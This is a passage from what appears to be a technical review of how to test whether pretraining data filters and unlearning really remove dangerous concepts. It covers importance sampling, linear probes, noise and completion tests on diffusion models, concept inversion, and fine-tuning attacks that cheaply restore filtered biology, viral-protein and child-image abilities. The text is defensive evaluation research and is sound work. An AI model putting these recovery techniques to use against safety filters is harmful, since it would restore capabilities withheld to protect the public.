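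Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples through importance sampling, which uses a second model that produces the rare output more often. They make this model by altering the original's internal activity to encourage harmful answers. They draw k answers x_i from the altered model q and weight each one by how much likelier it was under the original model p:

r̂ = (1/k) × Σ [p(x_i) / q(x_i)] × h(x_i),

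where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If 30% of the altered model's answers are harmful and each is one three-thousandth as likely under the original, the original's rate is 0.3/3,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's parameters, so an outside evaluator can't use it on most closed-weight models.

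It also depends on the altered model producing the right kinds of rare output. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the altered model rarely produces outputs that account for much of the original's risk, the sample may contain none of them, making the estimate too low, or it may contain one whose enormous weight dominates the result. This is a particular concern for filtered models. Angell and colleagues alter the model by weakening its refusals, but a model that lacks the concept isn't refusing to produce it. If the altered model also fails to produce the concept, the evaluator can't tell whether the concept is absent or the alteration was the wrong one.

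*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports similar problems when estimating rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and estimated the rate as exactly zero when it was not. A method that recombined parts of the model's internal activity avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as six steps with a 1 in 10 chance each make one event in a million. It was usually less biased, but they tested it only on models with one, two or four layers, and only for predicting single tokens. They recommend choosing a method according to which error is worse. For a filter meant to prevent grave harm, overestimating the rate is safer than underestimating it.

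All these forecasts also assume that future prompts will resemble the ones tested. Jones and colleagues point out that real adversaries change their prompts in response to the model. A forecast based on 1,000 ordinary rewordings can estimate what 100,000 more rewordings of the same kind would achieve, but not what would happen if someone invented a new kind of prompt.

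## Looking for the concept inside the model

A model can have an ability that even a very large prompting test misses, because no ordinary prompt brings it out. Testers with access to the model's parameters can find such abilities by reading its internal activity or interfering with how it generates an output. These tests also produce false positives, because several of them give the model part of the answer.

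### Abilities that appear before prompts work

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small diffusion models on drawings of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then asked for small blue circles, which the training data did not contain. As in Okawa's earlier experiments, a numerical code took the place of a caption. The group saved copies of each model throughout training and tried to get the missing drawing from them in three ways:

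- Ordinary prompting used the code for a small blue circle.
- Overprompting exaggerated the color in the code, asking for a more intense blue.
- A latent intervention left the request alone and changed the model's internal version of it, adding or subtracting the components that stood for properties such as "blue".

Overprompting and latent interventions got the model to draw a small blue circle in all five training runs from about 6,000 steps. Ordinary prompts worked from about 8,000 steps in some runs and never worked in the others. In the runs where they never worked, an evaluator who used only ordinary prompts would have wrongly concluded that the model could not draw the circle.

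To find out what the model was still learning after step 6,000, the researchers took the component that processes the code from a fully trained model and put it into earlier copies. Copies from about the point where the other two methods began to work could then draw small blue circles in response to ordinary prompts. By that point, the model had already learned to draw the circle but was still learning to connect the request with the drawing.

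None of the three methods worked before about step 6,000. This makes the result much more convincing because it suggests that the interventions brought out an ability the model already had.

In another experiment, which resembles caption filtering, the group deleted the word "red" from half the captions of red triangles and asked for a blue triangle, which the data lacked. Ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, but overprompting succeeded in every run from about step 1,000. The model had learned to generate blue triangles even when the missing words kept ordinary prompts from producing them. Creţu and colleagues' filter missed images of children whose captions never mention a child, so a model trained on those images might also be able to generate children even if ordinary prompts fail to produce them.

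Park and colleagues found a similar gap with photographs of faces. They held out women wearing hats from the training data, and ordinary prompts never produced images of them during two million training steps. Latent interventions produced such images from roughly step 500,000. But most of their experiments used toy drawings, and all of them held out a combination of properties that each appeared in the training data. The experiments do not show that a model can have a hidden ability to draw a property that was filtered out entirely.

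### Reading the concept with a linear probe

As a network processes an input, each layer turns it into a list of numbers, h. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts some property of the input from those numbers:

ŷ = w · h + b.

The evaluator fits the weights w and the constant b to labeled examples without changing the model. If the probe then predicts the property for new examples, h probably contains information about that property.

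In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) used probes on Evo 2, the genome model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect humans and other eukaryotes from its training data. They first ranked mutations in human viruses by the probability Evo 2 gave each mutated sequence. These rankings had an average correlation of only 0.034 with laboratory measurements, which suggests that the filter had worked. A probe on the model's internal activity reached 0.159, about as high as an ESM-2 model trained on data that included viral proteins. Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 already contained the knowledge.

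The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The researchers trained the probe on 400 measured mutations from each of 14 datasets and tested it on other mutations from the same datasets, but they gave ESM-2 no measurements. Some of what the probe predicted may have come from its training measurements rather than from Evo 2. Testing the probe on proteins left out of its training entirely would have been stricter.

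As a useful control, the researchers fitted the same kind of probe to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that was not trained on genetic sequences. Evo 2's probe did 52.8% better, which puts Llama's correlation at about 0.10. Roughly two-thirds of the probe's apparent success could therefore be obtained from a model without that training. The remaining third is better evidence that Evo 2 had learned something relevant.

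In a second test, the researchers trained a probe on 37 influenza strains and used it to predict how lethal 332 others were in mice. The correlation was 0.46 at Evo 2's best layer and about 0.26 at Llama's, a larger advantage for Evo 2 than in the first test. However, influenza strains are closely related, so a probe could do fairly well by matching each new strain to similar ones among the 37. The researchers tested no other virus for lethality. They describe the correlations for mutations as modest and say the model's current abilities can't easily be exploited for harm.

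Neither test shows how much information the filter removed, because nobody has a version of Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data to compare against. If a probe on that version also reached 0.16, the filter would have had no effect on what a probe can detect. If it reached 0.5, the filter would have removed most of the information.

Maiwald and colleagues trained probes on twin models to predict which parts of a protein touch despite being far apart in its sequence. The probes used each model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each position in the sequence influences the others. For a protein of L amino acids, the score was the share of the probe's L most confident predictions that were correct. Because the procedure was the same for both models, any help from the labels used to train the probes should have raised both scores.

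These probes measured the 2.8-point loss on viral proteins at 3 billion parameters. The loss was 1.70 points at 650 million parameters and 1.58 at 150 million. The filter had therefore changed the models' internal activity as well as their outputs. But the loss was small, probably because folding, like stability, follows physical rules that also apply to nonviral proteins.

### Recognizing a subject without knowing it

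A probe can also succeed on a model that has learned almost nothing about the subject. Rathi and Radford trained probes to tell medical tokens from others. The probes worked nearly as well on models trained without medical text as on models trained on unfiltered data, and the gap closed as the models grew. Yet the largest models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on medical exams.

Rathi and Radford give the same explanation as they did for refusal training, that telling familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones is enough. In the same way, a person who speaks no Finnish can often pick out a Finnish page from a pile of English ones. To check this, they trained probes to tell neurology text from infectious disease text. Both subjects were unfamiliar to the filtered models, and the probes struggled.

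An evaluator who had tested only "medical or not" would have wrongly concluded that the filter had failed. Evaluators should therefore probe for distinctions within the removed subject, preferably ones that require understanding the subject. Even finding these distinctions shows only that the information is present in the model, which may be unable to use it in an answer.

### Control tasks for probes

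Probes also give false alarms when they learn the task from the labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) explain that if a model's internal activity preserves everything about its input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from it. They measured this with a control task, whose answers are random, so the model cannot have known them.

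Their real task was to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or another part of speech, using the internal activity of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could succeed only by memorizing which word had which label. They defined selectivity as

accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

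| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real task, but the large neural network was nearly as good at learning arbitrary labels. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo had learned grammar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, still presents selectivity as the way to check whether a probe's success reflects what the model encodes.

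Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe on ELMo was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Results that report only the highest-scoring layer therefore call for caution.

For the mutation test on Evo 2, an evaluator could assign a random score to each position in a viral protein and train the probe to predict it. Each position's score must stay fixed, as each word's label did, so that the probe can memorize it. If the probe predicted the random scores nearly as well as the real measurements, the 0.159 would be weak evidence that the model contains the concept.

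Control tasks are also imperfect, because the control score depends on the model as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the researchers replaced a trained language model with one that had random parameters. Low selectivity may therefore partly reflect a model whose activity makes words easy to identify. Running the same probe on the unfiltered twin and on an untrained model helps separate the model's effect from the probe's.

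*Excess Separability* (2026) adds a control for surface differences by building the best possible classifier from the wording alone. Medical text is full of words that rarely appear elsewhere, so a program that only counts words could identify much of it without any language model. A probe is informative only to the extent that it outperforms the wording-only classifier.

The same paper points out that a probe's failure is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent the property. It shows only that a linear formula could not read the property at the chosen point. The information could be in another layer, or in a form that a linear formula can't use.

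### Completing an image or adding noise

Some tests for image models help or disturb the model while it generates an image. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) used seven unlearning methods to remove 13 concepts (ten objects and three art styles) from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then ran several of these tests to see whether each method had destroyed the model's knowledge of the concept or only taught it to avoid the concept.

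In the first test, the researchers covered part of a picture of the removed concept and had the edited model fill the gap. A classifier then recognized the concept in 62 to 69% of the completed pictures, depending on the removal method, compared with 78% for the unedited model. The classifier saw the whole picture, including the part left uncovered, so these scores don't show that every method failed. Two methods scored 62% and 64% even though they produced little or nothing meaningful in the gap. An evaluator should judge only the filled area, or at least run the classifier on the same pictures with the gap painted gray.

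The second test has the original model begin a picture and the edited model finish it. The original ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps. Early steps settle much of the layout and the rough shapes, so the edited model may need only to sharpen what it receives. The software can show the current estimate of the final image at any step, so an evaluator can check for this by looking at the estimate when the edited model takes over. If people already recognize the concept there, the edited model contributed little to producing it.

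The third test adds extra random noise after every denoising step:

z_(t−1) = (z_t − α × ε_θ) + η × ε.

The part in brackets removes the estimated noise as usual, and η sets how much fresh noise ε is added back. The idea is that an edited model has learned to avoid the path to the concept, and the added noise may push it back onto that path. This test doesn't give the model an image, so it can't supply the concept the way the other two can.

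The table shows how often a classifier recognized the removed concept under the second and third tests. It also includes results from the group's search for a new word embedding, and the recognition rate for unrelated concepts under ordinary prompts. ESD-x and ESD-u are versions of the unlearning method by Gandikota and colleagues.

| Unlearning method | Ordinary prompts | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Added noise | Embedding search | Unrelated concepts |
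|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

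All seven methods would have looked successful if tested only with prompts. The internal tests show differences between them, but the ranking can change from one test to another. STEREO suppressed the concept almost perfectly when noise was added, but when it finished pictures that the original model had begun, the concept appeared in a fifth of them. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several kinds of test.

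The three methods that best resisted these tests also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. A model that has become worse at generating images in general will fail the tests whether or not it still represents the concept. An evaluator should therefore also run each internal test on a concept from the retain domain, and treat a failure on the target concept as informative only if the model succeeds on the retained one.

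The results for added noise may partly reflect repeated tries. The group ran the test several times for each picture and kept the image that best matched the concept's name. It also tested three of the edited models with an ordinary random sampler, which adds a moderate amount of noise at each step and produced the concept in 13.0% of images for ESD-u, 20.4% for ESD-x and 16.9% for UCE. If those images came from single tries, keeping the better of two independent tries would raise the rates to about 24%, 37% and 31%. The extra noise gave 27.7%, 30.7% and 21.9%, so it may have added little beyond what a second try would. A fair comparison would give both samplers the same number of tries.

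The group also argues mathematically that adding noise gives an edited model some chance of producing the concept. But the argument assumes that the model still holds weak traces of the concept, which is what an evaluator of a filtered model needs to find out.

### Searching for an internal input

A user can send a model only words, and each word has a fixed embedding. Someone with the model's parameters can instead search for an embedding that belongs to no word. The method, called textual inversion, starts from a few example images of a concept and looks for the embedding v* that best helps the model remove noise from them:

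v* = arg min over v of the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, v, t)‖².

This is the squared error from ordinary training, but the parameters θ stay fixed and only v changes.

*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) adapts this search to seven unlearning methods and calls it concept inversion. In the main comparison, which covers four of the methods and ten kinds of object, a classifier recognized the removed object in 13.7% of images when the prompt named it and in 68.8% when the prompt used the embedding found by the search. The figure for the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 77.9%, so the search restored most of the lost ability.

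The new embeddings also worked in the unedited model. Pham and colleagues take this as further evidence that the methods had mostly blocked the concept's name and left the rest of the model's knowledge in place. They conclude that unlearning gives a "false sense of security".

*PROBE* (2026), which tests edited text-to-video models, warns that the best embedding a search finds may capture things that often appear with the concept instead of the concept itself. For example, a search on pictures of golf balls might find an embedding that produces lawns. The researchers therefore added a second measure to their search that ties the result to the original concept's structure in space and time. For still images, a judge who looks for the object itself would catch many such mistakes.

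In the counterpart for language models, O'Brien and colleagues used 32 biology questions to search for a change to the models' internal activity. The change they found raised the filtered models' scores only when the models could compare the answer choices. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to the search.

An evaluator could check whether the search had found only exam tricks by repeating it with 32 history questions. If the resulting change raised the biology scores just as much, it could not be revealing knowledge of biology. Running the original search on the unfiltered twin would show how much improvement to expect from a model that has the knowledge.

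### When the search supplies the concept

In all their image tests, Lu and colleagues and Pham and colleagues used models that had learned the concept before anyone edited them, so residual knowledge was the natural explanation when the concept came back. A filtered model may never have learned the concept. In that case, a search that uses example images could be teaching the concept instead of finding it.

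*TINA+* (2026) demonstrates the problem with a related method, diffusion inversion, which runs the generation process backward from a picture to find the random noise that would produce it. The paper applied this method to a diffusion model with completely random parameters, which had learned nothing about any picture. The model still turned the resulting noise into an image with some of the coarse structure of the original. A likeness obtained this way therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned the concept.

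The likely reason is the size of the input. Stable Diffusion generates a 512 by 512 pixel image from 16,384 numbers of starting noise, which is enough to hold a copy of the compressed picture. A word embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has only 768 numbers, so a search over embeddings can carry less information from the examples into the model. The resulting embedding can still describe something new in terms of things the model has already learned.

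Pham and colleagues wrote that if textual inversion could produce entirely new concepts, even filtering the data before training might not prevent harmful images. They ran two negative controls to check whether it could.

The first experiment used film characters and the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. According to the 2023 version of the paper, the group searched the LAION-5B collection for pictures of each character. Sonic and Miles Morales appeared many times, Gwen Stacy only a few times, and Spider-Man 2099 not at all, because his film came out after the dataset. Textual inversion worked much worse for the two characters that were rare or absent.

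For the second control, the researchers trained two small models on handwritten digits, one on all ten and one on all but 0. The search again worked worse when the training data lacked the concept.

Both results suggest that filtering can limit what an embedding search achieves. But the group shows sample pictures and gives no success rates, and "worse" could still mean partly successful. Spider-Man 2099 also resembles a character the model could already generate well, so a rough likeness of him would not have been surprising.

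An evaluator of a filtered model can turn this control into a measurement. The first step is to choose several harmless concepts that appeared after the model's training data was collected and that should be about as hard to draw as the filtered one. The evaluator then runs the same search, with the same number of example images, for the new concepts on the filtered model and for the filtered concept on both the filtered model and its twin. With the new concepts as the negative control g, and u and f again standing for the twin and the filtered model, the share of the ability that remains is

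(f − g) / (u − g).

Suppose the success rate is 80% for the twin, 50% for the filtered model and 45% for the new concepts. Without the control, the filtered model would seem to have kept 63% of the ability (50/80). Subtracting the control's 45% from both rates lowers that share to 14% (5/35), because most of the filtered model's 50% came from the example images.

The 50% figure still matters for misuse, since an adversary with the same images could run the same search. But because the search uses images of the concept, it cannot disprove the claim that a white-box search without new data won't find the concept. Adding noise could disprove that claim, as could a latent intervention built only from concepts that stayed in the training data, like the one that produced small blue circles.

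## Fine-tuning tests and the cost of restoring the concept

A search for a word embedding can adjust only 768 numbers, while fine-tuning can change millions or billions of parameters and so can add far more new information to a model. Fine-tuning a filtered model until it matches its unfiltered counterpart shows how much training is needed to restore the concept, but does not necessarily show what the model knew beforehand.

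### Uncovering and teaching

Fine-tuning can uncover an ability the model already had or teach it something new. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that tests of unlearning often fail to distinguish the two, so information supplied by the test looks like information that unlearning failed to remove.

A fine-tuning result disproves the claim that filtering removed a concept only if fine-tuning uncovered the concept rather than taught it. If the model learned the concept during fine-tuning, the claim may still be true, since most models can learn something new. This distinction matters less for the risk from an open-weight model, because an adversary ends up with the ability either way.

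The data an adversary needs depends on whether fine-tuning uncovers an ability the model already has or teaches it the concept. Harmless data may be enough to uncover the ability, while teaching the concept requires material about it. A company that sells fine-tuning of a closed-weight model could therefore stop customers from teaching the concept by screening their data, but screening might not stop them from uncovering an existing ability.

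One way to tell whether fine-tuning uncovers a concept the model still has or teaches it anew is to fine-tune on unrelated data, which can't teach the concept. O'Brien and colleagues did this with Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' biology scores did not rise, so the filter had probably left little for fine-tuning to uncover.

A rise would have been harder to interpret, as an experiment by Maiwald and colleagues shows. They fine-tuned their 3-billion-parameter protein models on laboratory measurements of mutations in nonviral proteins. The filtered model's average correlation when predicting mutations in viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. But the unfiltered model also improved, from about 0.257 to 0.305, so the gap between the two shrank by only about a fifth. Most of the filtered model's gain came from getting better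 at the task in general. Evaluators should therefore give both models the same fine-tuning before comparing them.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used a stricter test. They fine-tuned language models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then tested them on other removed facts that nobody could guess from the first group. Strangers' birthdays would be suitable, because knowing one person's birthday doesn't help with guessing another's. The fine-tuning could not have taught the models the second group of facts, yet it restored 88% of their pre-unlearning accuracy on them, which suggests that the unlearning methods had mostly made the facts harder to reach.

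If a filter worked, the same test should restore almost nothing. But much technical knowledge doesn't divide into independent facts. Someone who studies half of a virology textbook can guess some of the other half, so a modest gain on the untaught half would not prove that the model already knew it. Deeb and Roger found signs that unlearning looks more robust when the removed facts were learned in an extra round of fine-tuning rather than in pretraining. An evaluator who tests with invented facts should therefore add them to the pretraining data.

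Maiwald and colleagues found that removing some viral families from the training data of 650-million-parameter protein models had little effect on how well the models predicted the others. This is indirect evidence that the models learned each family mainly from its own sequences, so most of the performance restored by fine-tuning on removed families probably came from the fine-tuning data. When the group left retroviruses out of the fine-tuning data, performance on the other families recovered with a similar amount of fine-tuning. An evaluator who repeats this should also check the score on the withheld family, because any improvement there could not have come from that family's own sequences.

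Learning speed gives another clue, because a model with hidden knowledge of a concept should learn it faster than one that never saw it. Suppose that the filtered model needs n_f examples to reach a chosen score and a control without the concept needs n₀. The share of the work that earlier knowledge saves is

1 − n_f / n₀.

For an image model, a concept newer than its training data can again serve as the control. If the model needs 200 pictures to learn the control concept and 50 to learn the filtered one, its earlier knowledge has reduced the number of pictures needed by 75%. Some of that reduction may come from related subjects that the developer chose to keep, so it doesn't prove that the filter missed anything.

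### Restoring a filtered ingredient

Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered image models on 1,000 captioned images of children. They left out images of children wearing glasses because they assumed that an offender could find ordinary pictures of children more easily than illegal ones, and that the model would already know the other concept. Fine-tuning took 16 minutes on one GPU.

The table compares the filtered and unfiltered models' images of the stand-in, a child wearing glasses. It shows how much lower the raters' confidence was for the filtered models' images, on a seven-point scale, and how much older the children in them looked.

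| Dataset | Confidence gap before | Confidence gap after | Age gap before | Age gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 2.4 points | 0.9 points | 7.9 years | 2.6 years |
| LAION-Face | 2.1 points | 0.4 points | 7.3 years | 3.3 years |

After fine-tuning, the LAION-Face model had the same query budget as its unfiltered counterpart, and the CC3M model needed only one more image than its counterpart. The fine-tuning took sixteen minutes, far less effort than training from scratch, which is the group's standard for open-weight models.

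The experiment does not show how much the 1,000 images taught the models about children's appearance. The training data still included the images of children that the filter had missed, but none had a caption containing a word on the filter's list, as the fine-tuning images did. Fine-tuning may therefore have mainly connected the word with an appearance the models had partly learned. An evaluator could test this explanation with a harmless concept such as dogs, by fine-tuning one model whose filter missed some pictures of dogs and another whose training data contained none.

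The same researchers also tested personalization, a kind of fine-tuning that teaches a model to draw a particular person or thing from a few pictures. They personalized the filtered and unfiltered models on their photographs of the three child actors, which took 36 minutes per child. Filtering did not significantly change how confident the raters were that the generated images showed a child wearing glasses, or that they showed the right child.

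That comparison used only five raters and 30 images per model, so it could have missed a small effect. For CC3M, the difference in confidence ranges from 0.8 points lower for the filtered model to 0.1 points higher (95% confidence interval). Even a 0.8-point loss would be only a third of the loss that filtering caused when the researchers used prompts alone.

### Teaching a concept newer than the model

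Even a perfect filter would not have prevented this kind of adaptation. Creţu and colleagues could not get Stable Diffusion 1.4 to produce Sprigatito, a Pokémon character newer than the model, by prompting. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures, it drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 images, which gives a query budget of two. One of the researchers judged the images.

The character's name contains *gatito*, Spanish for "kitten", which might have helped the text encoder, so the group scrambled the letters and repeated the experiment. When they fine-tuned only the denoising network, the model learned the character and could place it in a forest, but it could not reliably add glasses. When they fine-tuned the text encoder as well, it succeeded in 85 of 100 images.

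These results are clear evidence that fine-tuning taught Stable Diffusion a new design. They don't show that 200 pictures would be enough for every concept, because the model had already learned from an enormous collection that included cats and cartoon characters, and needed to learn only this one design. A concept with fewer related images in the training data might require more pictures.

### Language models under fine-tuning

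O'Brien and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the effects of filtering can survive fine-tuning. They trained filtered models on 24,453 biology documents for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by methods applied after pretraining, though not when the prompt also supplied the relevant text.

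The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount". Anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one full run requires roughly

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 12.6 exaFLOPs,

where an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations. At the efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assume, this would take a modern data-center GPU about 10 hours. They put the cost at about $50.

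Maiwald and colleagues describe 305 million tokens of fine-tuning as enough to undo the filter, for less than $100, while O'Brien and colleagues describe it as the amount their models resisted. If the models had not fully recovered the concept by the end of fine-tuning, full recovery would cost at least $50. In either case, the cost of computing would not stop a determined person.

O'Brien and colleagues also ran fine-tuning attacks on models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. These models did not consistently resist the attacks better than unfiltered models, which supports the view that filtering is less effective at preventing fine-tuning from restoring a propensity than from restoring knowledge.

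Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal activity on the forget domain toward a random pattern. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its prediction error matched the unfiltered model's. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering required 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU. Keeping medical tokens in the text but excluding them from the training objective required 3 times as many, and replacing them with a blank marker required 13 times as many.

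The models treated with RMU started with much higher error on medical text than the filtered models, but their error fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began. The filtered models improved more gradually. We would expect this pattern if RMU had hidden knowledge and filtering had kept most of it from forming. It also shows that a poor score before fine-tuning does not predict resistance to fine-tuning.

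### Suppressing the concept during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, looked for a way to make filtered models harder to restore. They filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data but used some of them as negative examples. Most training steps lowered the model's prediction error on the remaining text in the usual way. At regular intervals, one step instead raised its error on the removed medical documents:

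θ ← θ + c × η × ∇L_medical(θ).

Here L_medical is the error on those documents, ∇ is the direction in which it rises fastest, η is the usual step size, and c sets the strength of the suppression. The formula is simplified because the actual steps went through an optimizer, which also uses running averages of past updates.

The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. For the models in the last two columns, the researchers also filtered documents.

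| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | With RMU | With suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression multiplied the fine-tuning needed to restore the concept by 20, but the absolute amounts are tiny. The 0.10 million tokens that undid document filtering are about as much text as one novel, and processing them takes about two seconds by the same estimate as before. With suppression, it takes about 40 seconds.

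The comparison between sizes is also imperfect, because the researchers used weaker suppression and stronger token filtering for the largest models and trained each model only once. On medical questions, the suppressed models scored lower than the document-filtered ones throughout the attack, but by the end the token-filtered models were about as resistant as the suppressed ones.

Suppression had a small effect on general text but did more harm to performance on biology, the nearest subject the researchers wanted to keep. In the smallest models, suppression raised the error on correct answers to biology questions by 1.01 relative to an unfiltered model, compared with 0.49 for document filtering alone. In the largest models, the increases were 0.59 for suppression and 0.44 for document filtering alone.

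The researchers also tried letting the ordinary and suppressing steps share the optimizer's running averages. In a small model, this made suppression look far stronger before fine-tuning. The error on medical papers was 10.99 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.47 when the averages were separate. Yet the two versions needed similar amounts of fine-tuning to recover, 1.62 and 1.66 times as much as document filtering alone. An evaluator who measured only the initial error would have chosen the shared version, which also did far more damage to the model's performance on biology.

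Suppression also weakens the usual argument for filtering, that the model never saw the removed documents, because the model trained on some of them in reverse. Some of the added resistance could come from learned avoidance. Deeb and Roger's test would help check this, because fine-tuning on half of the medical facts should restore the other, independent half only if the model had already learned it.

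### Protein models

Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned filtered protein models on the 434,907 viral sequences that one of their filters had removed. They counted a model as recovered once it did at least as well as the unfiltered model of the same size. The largest model needed 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, or $47 to $79 of GPU time, to recover at predicting hidden amino acids. The ability to predict the effects of mutations recovered sooner, after 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs. These figures are ranges because the group tested the models only at intervals during fine-tuning.

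Performance recovered on average by the end of fine-tuning, but some individual viral datasets still showed a shortfall. Fine-tuning also made the 650-million-parameter models slightly worse at nonviral proteins, by 0.011 to 0.026 nats. An adversary who cares only about viruses would hardly notice this loss, since the same fine-tuning closed a gap of roughly 0.4 nats on viral proteins.

To check whether the recovered model could fully replace the unfiltered one, the group trained both further on laboratory measurements of viral and nonviral proteins. On held-out viral measurements, the two models' correlations differed by only 0.001. The filtered model without recovery ended 0.063 below the unfiltered one. Recovery had therefore restored the model's usefulness as a starting point for further training, as well as its test scores.

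### Fine-tuning without an unfiltered twin

Tests of released models usually lack this comparison. Scale AI, describing the study that applied probes to Evo 2, says that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it. "Recover" suggests that the model had the knowledge before fine-tuning, but a fine-tuning test alone cannot show that.

Black and colleagues (2025) had earlier fine-tuned Evo 2 on the excluded viral genomes, showing that a user can improve the released model. Without an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, their result can't show whether fine-tuning completely undid the filter's effect, or even whether that effect was large.

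Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It then compared the fine-tuned model with its closed-weight model o3 and with other open-weight models. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, and OpenAI concluded that the model would add little to what existing open models could do.

This kind of comparison can inform a release decision even without an unfiltered twin, because that decision depends on how much the model adds to what people can already obtain. The comparison does not measure how much the pretraining filter contributed. Its result depends on how closely the developer's fine-tuning matches what an adversary would do, and on which other models are available at the time.

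### Why the costs differ so much

The studies disagree by several orders of magnitude about how much fine-tuning a filter can withstand.

| Study | Subject removed | Test of recovery | Fine-tuning data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | Error on medical papers | 0.10 million tokens | Full recovery |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology | Exam accuracy | 305 million tokens | Scores stayed low |
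| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | Error on viral proteins | 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens | Full recovery |
| Creţu and colleagues | Images of children | Human ratings | 1,000 images | Nearly full recovery |

The two language studies differ by a factor of about 3,000 in tokens, probably largely because they used different measures. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary, layout and stock phrases. It can learn these from a few papers, while exam questions test particular facts that may appear in only one document. A model could therefore match its twin's prediction error long before it had learned the same facts.

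Using the unfiltered model's score as the target also makes recovery look easier. Glarou and Jaggi, like Rathi and Radford, compared a filtered model that had just been fine-tuned on medical papers with an unfiltered model that had not. Some of the apparent recovery must come from practice with that kind of text. Fine-tuning the unfiltered model in the same way would change the target and give a higher, more informative estimate of how much fine-tuning recovery takes.

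How quickly a filtered model catches up also depends on the strength of the unfiltered model it is compared with. If the unfiltered model is weak, the filtered model can match it quickly even if it has learned little medicine. Glarou and Jaggi's largest models were trained on about 20 billion tokens, compared with 550 billion for O'Brien and colleagues' models.

The amount of fine-tuning needed to restore a concept depends on how the data was filtered. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, recovery took about nine times as much fine-tuning when medical tokens were replaced with a marker as when whole documents were filtered. In Glarou and Jaggi's models, it took only about twice as much. The two studies used different model sizes and cutoffs, so neither ratio applies to token filtering in general. The amount needed also varies within a single forget domain. In Maiwald and colleagues' 650-million-parameter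 models, performance on some groups of viral proteins had recovered by the first test, while another group took at least seven times as much computation.

An evaluator can reduce this confusion by scoring the same fine-tuned model in several ways, such as prediction error, exam accuracy and performance on a practical task. If prediction error recovers after a thousand steps but exam accuracy does not, the developer should report both results, because either one alone would misrepresent how strong the filter is.

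### Whether larger models cost more to restore

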